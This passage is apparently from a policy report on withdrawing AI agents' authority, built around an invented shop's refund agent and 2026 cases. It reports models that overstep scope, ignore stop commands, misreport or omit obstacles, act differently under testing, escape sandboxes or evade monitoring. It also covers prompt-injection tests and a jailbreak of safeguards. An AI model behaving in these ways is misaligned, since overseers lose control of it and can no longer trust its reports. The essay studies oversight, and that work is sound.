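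This works well if A, B and C are companies, but an AI agent in the middle of the chain has no money to pay a claim. The shop would therefore have to contract with the refund agent's supplier, and that supplier with the tracking company. The signatures on the reports also prove only who made them, not that the reports are true.

As delegation chains grow longer, it becomes unreasonable to expect the original delegator to inspect every agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. With present agents, accepting liability could only mean that a company had promised to pay. Asking for renewed authority protects the delegator only if these requests are rare enough for her to read them properly.

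### Automated approval in Claude Code

Anthropic made one of the largest recent changes to what agents may do without asking when it replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company offered auto mode to Team plan customers as a research preview in March and opened it to everyone in July. On 7 August it announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced the same change for most Claude apps, starting the following week.

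Anthropic, the developer, made this decision for everyone who had not already chosen a setting. Users who had set a different default kept it, and an administrator's setting for a team took precedence over Anthropic's. Anyone could switch modes. For enterprise customers, auto mode stayed optional at first to give their administrators time to review it, and Anthropic promised to email the administrators before changing the default.

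Treating large companies and individuals differently is defensible, because a large company has someone whose job includes reviewing such a change. But an individual had one week's notice and probably knew less about the risks. She could object by changing a setting, but that protected her only if she understood what the new default meant.

Switching to auto mode narrowed the agent's authority for users who had turned the prompts off and for those with very broad standing rules, which auto mode ignores. It expanded the agent's authority for users who had been reading and answering each prompt.

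An update that improves a check on average can also introduce new failures. Besides running its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic strengthened the check using results from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

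A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with auto mode on. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. By the rule of three, the success rate is below about 4% if only the scenarios count, or about 0.4% if every run counts. Without auto mode, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%, so the test is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. The firm also designed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the current ones might succeed more often.

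There is less evidence for the October extension. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published concern Claude Code. Data from programmers, who can often undo an agent's mistake, provide little evidence of how often an agent will email the wrong client.

Anthropic also had something to gain. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which makes the product easier to sell. Its confidence in auto mode seems sincere. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's staff as saying that almost everyone there uses it, though they are unusually expert users.

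### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has decided against expanding an AI system's authority. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, where the model would do harder tasks with less human help. On 28 September it said it had dropped the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards.

In some internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation and on how it told users about its work. The model had improved on what she called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag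 Safety Concerns*. The two results may be connected, because a model that has learned to keep trying when it meets an obstacle may also keep trying when the obstacle is a limit on its authority.

OpenAI deserves credit for deciding against its commercial interest a day before its annual developer conference, but outsiders could not check the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. The press accounts quote Jain but do not mention the board committee that can delay launches, so it is unclear whether the committee took part. Customers who wanted the model could not challenge the result, nor could anyone who thought earlier models should have failed too.

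OpenAI judged each model separately. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same generation. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports the company's claim that Terra was more likely than the previous Terra to stay within scope and to disclose its limitations honestly. Terra reached the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A fixed rule requires safeguards at that level, even during development. OpenAI seems to have relied more on judgement to decide whether a model stays within scope well enough to release.

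OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Before allowing wider use of the model inside the company, OpenAI had tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

Yet the new model had a weakness close to one that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. In the "Blocker Deception" section of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its report on safety tests, OpenAI acknowledges that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI said it was investigating the omissions.

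GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra and faced the same standard, or the standard may have changed. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That timing is a good reason to want someone without a financial stake in the release to see the scores, though it does not show that commercial pressure decided whether to release the model.

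Even complete scores might mislead, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than at work, a clean test record gives no reliable upper limit on its failures at work.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Outsiders did test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how this biosecurity organisation received access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With some of the outer safeguards switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. (Variants with the full safeguards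 had refused throughout.)

The testing led to a definite improvement, but SecureBio's role was only to test and report, and OpenAI decided how to respond to the findings. SecureBio also had less than three weeks to test, and it examined biology rather than whether the model stays within its scope.

An embedded evaluator would work inside the developer and could follow a model for much longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have seen how GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same tests. But working alongside a company's staff for months might make an evaluator more sympathetic to their deadlines.

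On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

By early December there was little public sign that either commitment had affected a decision to release a model. Trump had named Jay Clayton to lead a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to Gizmodo, but that appointment did not itself place an auditor inside a company. Bloomberg's account of the November release describes OpenAI's new precautions without mentioning an embedded evaluator or auditor. This is weak evidence that there were none, because they could have been working there without publicity.

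Evaluators' influence will depend on terms that the public commitments don't specify. If the developer chooses the evaluator, can end the arrangement and may keep the findings private, the evaluator can improve the evidence, but the developer still decides alone. Customers and regulators could object before a release if the evaluator had the right to publish its findings. An evaluator with the right to delay the release would share in the decision and have a duty to explain why it had let a model through.

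## Who should be able to withdraw it

The finance director will find it easier to accept a £100 limit if she knows someone can quickly withdraw the agent's authority. The shop's agent pays about 34 refunds an hour, averaging £20, so if it starts paying the wrong people, each hour of delay costs up to £680. The clerk will probably notice first, but the head of customer service granted the authority, IT controls the credential and the supplier runs the software. Unless they agree beforehand who may act, each could reasonably wait for one of the others.

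### Stopping, suspending, ending and restoring

"Switching it off" can mean several things, and an organisation may want different people to do them.

| Act | What changes | In the invented shop | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | An action under way halts, but the agent keeps its authority | A clerk halts a batch of refunds | Anyone on the staff |
| Suspending | The agent may not act until someone restores its authority | The payment program rejects every refund the agent requests | Any clerk, or an automatic limit |
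| Ending | The authority is over, and the agent would need a new grant | The shop cancels the agent's credentials and goes back to clerks | The head of customer service |
| Restoring | Suspended authority resumes, perhaps with a narrower scope | The agent may pay refunds of up to £20 for a week | The head of customer service and the finance director together |

Someone who can stop an agent's action usually also needs the power to suspend its authority, because otherwise the agent can start again. For example, a clerk who halts one batch of bad refunds may see the next begin a minute later.

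Ending the authority doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into AI systems, compares cancelling an agent's authority to a principal ending an agency relationship at common law. Under common law, a principal can still be bound to people who dealt with the agent before they heard that the relationship had ended. Likewise, if the shop's agent promised a customer a refund on Monday, withdrawing the agent's authority on Tuesday would not let the shop ignore the promise.

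### Why many people should be able to stop it and few to restore it

Suppose the shop pays its clerk £15 an hour. During a suspension she has to handle the agent's 34 refunds an hour herself, which takes 68 minutes and costs £17. If the agent was paying every refund wrongly, each hour of suspension would save £680, so suspending it would be worthwhile even if the clerk's suspicion had only a 2.5% chance of being right. If the suspected fault affected one refund in ten, each hour would save £68, and the chance would have to be at least 25%.

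The same figures are a reason for caution about restoring the authority. Waiting an hour too long costs £17, while restoring it an hour too soon could cost £680. Restoring it also requires different knowledge from withdrawing it. The clerk can tell from one refund to a stranger's card that something is wrong, but somebody has to find the cause and check that it has gone before anyone can know it is safe to resume.

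Letting more people stop the agent also makes it more likely that someone will. If each of ten employees has a 30% chance of noticing a fault within an hour, and they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 97%. But people who notice a fault may not act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station in Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. The shop should therefore let every employee suspend the agent but also make one person on each shift responsible for doing so when necessary.

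Critics of easy stopping worry about mistakes, abuse and the harm an interruption can do. Mistakes are tolerable at the shop because, if each of the ten employees had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each day, there would be about one every ten days, at a cost of £17 an hour.

The risk of abuse is a good reason not to let every customer suspend the whole agent. A fraudster might suspend it so that all refund requests went to an overworked clerk, who would have little time to examine the fraudulent one.

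Interrupting a system can also be dangerous. Perez contrasts the escalator with a process plant, where operators must shut equipment down in a safe order, and a railway, where stopping one train affects others. If a hospital used an AI system to adjust medication, cutting its power might leave a patient without a drug she needed. Stopping such a system has to mean moving it to a safe state designed in advance, such as keeping the dose at its last setting and calling a nurse.

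In Toyota's car factories, any worker can pull a cord to summon a team leader, and the line halts only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. This reduces the disruption from false alarms. It suits work in which a short delay before stopping is harmless, but would be a poor design for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

Factories also limit who can restart a machine under repair. Each worker repairing it puts their own padlock on its power switch, and US safety rules generally allow only that worker to remove the lock. The shop need not let its clerk veto the return of the agent's authority, but the managers should have to ask her what she saw before they restore it.

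### What makes a withdrawal take effect

Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, had the right to stop her OpenClaw agent when it was deleting her email, and she tried to. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent had handled a test inbox successfully for weeks before Yue gave it access to her real one. The real inbox was so much larger that the agent condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and Yue believes it lost her instruction at that point.

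Yue sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. She "had to RUN" to the computer running it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, and the agent stopped only when she ended its processes there. Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the agent wrote to Yue that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

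Yue's messages failed to stop the agent because they were only more text for it to interpret. Ending the processes worked because an operating system can close a program regardless of what the program is doing. But unless Yue also cancelled the agent's access to her email, anyone who restarted it would have restored its power to delete. The agent replied that it remembered her instruction, had broken it, and had now saved a strict rule against doing so again. That is a weak reason to restore its authority, because the agent would also be responsible for remembering the new rule.

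Withdrawal is more reliable when the agent does not hold the credentials it needs to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of technical proposals, describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials for outside services. In the shop, the payment program would hold the key to the payment account, and the agent could only ask it to pay. A clerk could then suspend the agent by changing one setting in the payment program, whether or not the agent understood or agreed.

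Credentials that expire help when nobody is available to change the setting. If the agent's token lasts a ten-hour working day, a thief who copies it in the morning could use it until the evening. If it lasts fifteen minutes and the shop refuses to renew it, average refunds could cost at most £170 before it expires. But a fault in the renewal system would stop every agent at once. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a credential that limits an agent's authority to a set period and names its human owner, so that whoever discovers a problem knows whom to call.

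Withdrawal must also reach any system to which the agent has delegated work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can continue to run, unseen, after someone has terminated the agent that launched them. One solution is to make each sub-agent's credential depend on regular proof that the launching agent is still running, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) calls a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops, the sub-agents lose their authority within a known time. *Law at the Speed of AI* would instead cancel every credential derived from the original one. An unauthorized copy of the agent would have no such credential to cancel, so that proposal relies on other parties to refuse to deal with it.

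Cancelling everything below the refund agent can go too far, because the shop's parcel-tracking agent may also work for the sales department, which has done nothing wrong. *VERA* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, would withdraw one link in the delegation chain and leave running any agent that still had valid authority from someone else. The sales department's parcel searches could then continue while the refund agent's stopped.

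Authority is hardest to withdraw when work is half-finished. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why the obvious checks can mislead. Suppose that at 10:59 the payment company accepts twelve refunds into a queue, and it does not check the agent's token again before it sends the money. At 11:00 the shop cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and confirms that its program has closed. The shop believes the agent has stopped, but another £240 still goes out.

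The main protocols through which agents use tools and work with one another don't solve this problem, because they treat cancellation as a request. Zhu and Wang propose that, after a recorded moment, every service that can carry out an action should refuse anything that depends on the old authority. Each service should also account for what it accepted before that moment. The system may report that the authority has run out only when all the accounts agree. If a service does not reply, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer does not turn it into a success. Their software passed all 17 tests they set for it, but no commercial provider took part, and a shop whose payment company refused to supply the information would be left with an indeterminate result.

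Even with a complete account, the shop still has to decide what to do with the twelve refunds. The managers could let them through, try to recall them or have a clerk contact each customer. They should decide before an emergency which faults call for which response. They also need a list of orders that the agent had refunded but not yet marked as refunded. Otherwise the clerk who takes over might pay those customers twice.

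The controls in current products often fall short of this standard. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that none had pause, cancel and timeout controls that always prevented further actions.

In a study of real incidents, Perez also finds weakness in the technical means of stopping AI systems. Two language models from different laboratories classified about 1,400 reports of harm from AI, of which 1,213 were usable, and in roughly 80% nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped an agent but no one did, the missing element was mostly the technical means, while for harms such as false information it was mostly legal or institutional authority. Reported incidents are not a representative sample, and no stop was possible in some of them, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often people fail to act. The difference in what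 was missing still suggests that new legal powers will do little about agents unless somebody also builds the technical means to use them.

### Five possible holders of the power

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (whoever watches the agent at work) | Often sees the fault first and can act in minutes | May not know its cause or what an interruption would do | Stop and suspend |
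| Delegator | Knows the purpose of the work and answers for the results | Loses the savings, so may wait too long | Suspend, end and, with a second person's agreement, restore |
| Developer | Sees failures across customers and can disable a faulty version everywhere | Loses sales, and cannot see what each customer depends on | Suspend a faulty version and supply evidence that it has fixed the fault |
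| Regulator | Has no sales to lose and can force a company to act | Usually slower, and relies on information from others | Suspend or end, with published reasons and a right of appeal |
| Affected people | May feel the harm before anyone else knows of it | Cannot see the rest of the system, and some would misuse the power | Halt the action that affects them and have a person review it |

These powers work best together, because the clerk can act within minutes and the developer can act on faults she can't see. Giving a power to one holder rarely requires taking it from another. The power to restore the agent's authority is an exception, because if any one of the five could use it alone, the most optimistic of them would in effect decide for all.

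### People who have no way to object

Affected people currently have the least power of the five. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, to see what a reader could learn about how each system was controlled.

| What the document describes | Clearly described in |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses its tools | 40 of 63 |
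| Records of what the agent does | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the harm | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action | 1 |

Nearly half of the documents clearly acknowledge that agents affect people who did not delegate anything to them. Only one clearly describes a way to challenge an action, and it is a general work on designing AI that people can contest, not an account of a working agent.

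Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step, the work of checking moves elsewhere. If the system offers only a record afterwards, users and affected people have to do the checking, often too late to prevent the harm. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox. The study is good evidence of what developers and researchers choose to publish, but weaker evidence of what affected people can do, because a company may handle complaints through a process that isn't described in its technical documents. One person did most of the classification, and the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail.

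In the invented shop, the omission would matter if a refund for a gift went to the wrong card. The person who lost the money may never have written to the agent and might not know that one was involved. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action an identifier that an affected person can quote, naming whoever reviews challenges, and keeping the evidence long enough for people to discover the problem. People who never used the agent must also be able to challenge its actions.

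A challenge can suspend part of the agent's authority and leave the rest in place. Someone who quotes an order number could freeze the refund on that order until a clerk looks at it, and three complaints about misdirected money within an hour could suspend all payments automatically. A fraudster would need genuine order numbers from several customers to trigger that suspension. A courier whose website the agent was overloading could ask the shop to stop the agent from visiting the site, which would disrupt the shop very little.

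Some affected organisations can protect themselves, as Hugging Face did when it detected and stopped the OpenAI agents without knowing whose they were, but most individuals cannot. Huang cites a figure that only 28% of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions with a human sponsor. If that is roughly right, many people who complain would reach a company that cannot tell them who is in charge of the agent.

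### Developers that paused their own systems

Developers withdrew or limited their own systems several times in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

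In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The company resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October.

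In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had similarly halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept a delay to fix a problem, and only they could have acted so directly on their own internal systems. But in each case the company that stopped the work also decided when it was safe to resume. The day before OpenAI disclosed its restart, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its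 safeguards for systems in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An outside evaluator with access could have checked them before the agents regained their authority.

Outsiders also learn of these decisions mainly when the company tells them. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail about that attack. Developers do not always stop soon enough, either. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour.

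Competition gives developers a reason to delay withdrawing an AI system's authority. Suppose a month's pause would cost a developer £100 million in sales to its rivals and prevent an expected £300 million of harm. If the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of that harm, pausing would save it £60 million, leaving it £40 million worse off. Everyone together would still be £300 million better off, because the developer's lost sales would be its rivals' gain.

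Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly in response to this kind of pressure. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

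A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, less careful companies may build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. But the new policy's commitment to pause is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when every company is most tempted to take risks. Anthropic also has to judge for itself how large its lead is.

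The pauses in August show that Anthropic will still stop some work without the old pledge. They are only modest evidence that it would stop developing its main models, because suspending a set of tests would set the company back far less. A developer should therefore have the power to stop its own systems, and a duty to use it, but it is unwise to give that power only to a company that is competing with others. A rule that held all developers to the same standard would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

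### Powers of public authorities

In June 2026 the US government showed that a state can act quickly but with clumsy results. Anthropic had publicly released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A small group of approved organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Perez writes that on 12 June, after someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

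The government did not publish the order, its legal basis or a specific finding about national security. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

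The staged return is the best part of the episode, because access widened only after evidence of a repair. Perez finds that the law almost entirely neglects this step. In a survey of forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when it could resume.

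The European Commission has clearer powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie most agents. The EU AI Act allows it to evaluate such a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding, which may solve the problem without removing the model from the market.

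The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these rules from August 2026. Withdrawing a model is too broad a response to most agent failures, because it would stop the hospital's assistant and the comedy writer's along with the shop's refund agent. It suits a danger in the model itself, but it does not correct a shop's mistake in giving a sound model access it should not have.

A regulator can withdraw authority more precisely if a company needs a separate permit for each use. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers had intended after a collision. Pulling over is safe after most crashes, but this time the taxi dragged her about six metres.

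On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver. It judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a human driver on board, so the suspension narrowed its authority to testing with more supervision. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department to get the permits back. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

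The case supports giving regulators the power to suspend, but the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and the regulator depended on Cruise for much of its information. Companies should therefore be required to hand over evidence quickly and completely.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles responsibility before any crash by allowing a vehicle to be authorised as self-driving only if a company takes general responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to carry out its duties. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The Secretary of State can vary or suspend the authorisation as well as withdraw it. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

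Most AI agents have no equivalent of the UK scheme, because nobody has to authorise them before they start work. Requiring a permit for every agent that issues refunds would cost far more than it saved. But the scheme is a good model for agents that control vehicles, medicines or power supplies, because it makes one named company accountable and gives an outside authority the power to intervene.

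### When nobody is left to do the work

The right to withdraw an agent's authority is of little use if the organisation can no longer manage without the agent. Before the invented shop used an agent, its 400 daily refunds took clerks 13 hours and 20 minutes. If staff cuts have since left only one clerk available, for seven hours a day, she could handle 210 requests a day without the agent, and the backlog would grow by 190 a day. After about sixteen days, a new customer would wait more than two weeks for a refund. UK law generally gives a shop fourteen days to repay someone who returns an online order, so the shop would soon be breaking the law.

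A manager who knows this may leave a faulty agent running. If it pays one refund in fifty wrongly, at a cost of about £136 a day, she may prefer that loss to a queue of angry customers. She can still formally withdraw its authority, but the earlier staff cuts have made that very hard to do. A supplier or government can also withdraw the agent without asking her. If it had run on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the shop would have needed about 215 hours of clerks' time to cover the nineteen days before the model returned worldwide.

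Staff can lose skill even if they stay in their jobs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the hospitals introduced the tool and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared different patients over two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The result is still a warning to any organisation that expects its experts to take over from AI at short notice.

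The shop can keep its power to withdraw the agent's authority by practising. If it suspended the agent for one day a month, the clerks would handle all 400 of that day's requests. They normally spend three hours a day on difficult requests and checks, and would need another 10 hours and 20 minutes, which would cost £155 at £15 an hour. The shop would learn whether the suspension works, whether the instructions are up to date and how many people it needs. It could also arrange for temporary staff or keep a simple program, with no language model, that pays only the most straightforward refunds.

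A hospital or power company would need more than a monthly exercise, because a backlog there can injure people. Before it delegates such work, it should decide how long it could safely run without the AI system and keep enough trained staff to run for that long. If it can't afford those staff, it can't safely withdraw the authority, so it should include their cost when it first decides whether to delegate.
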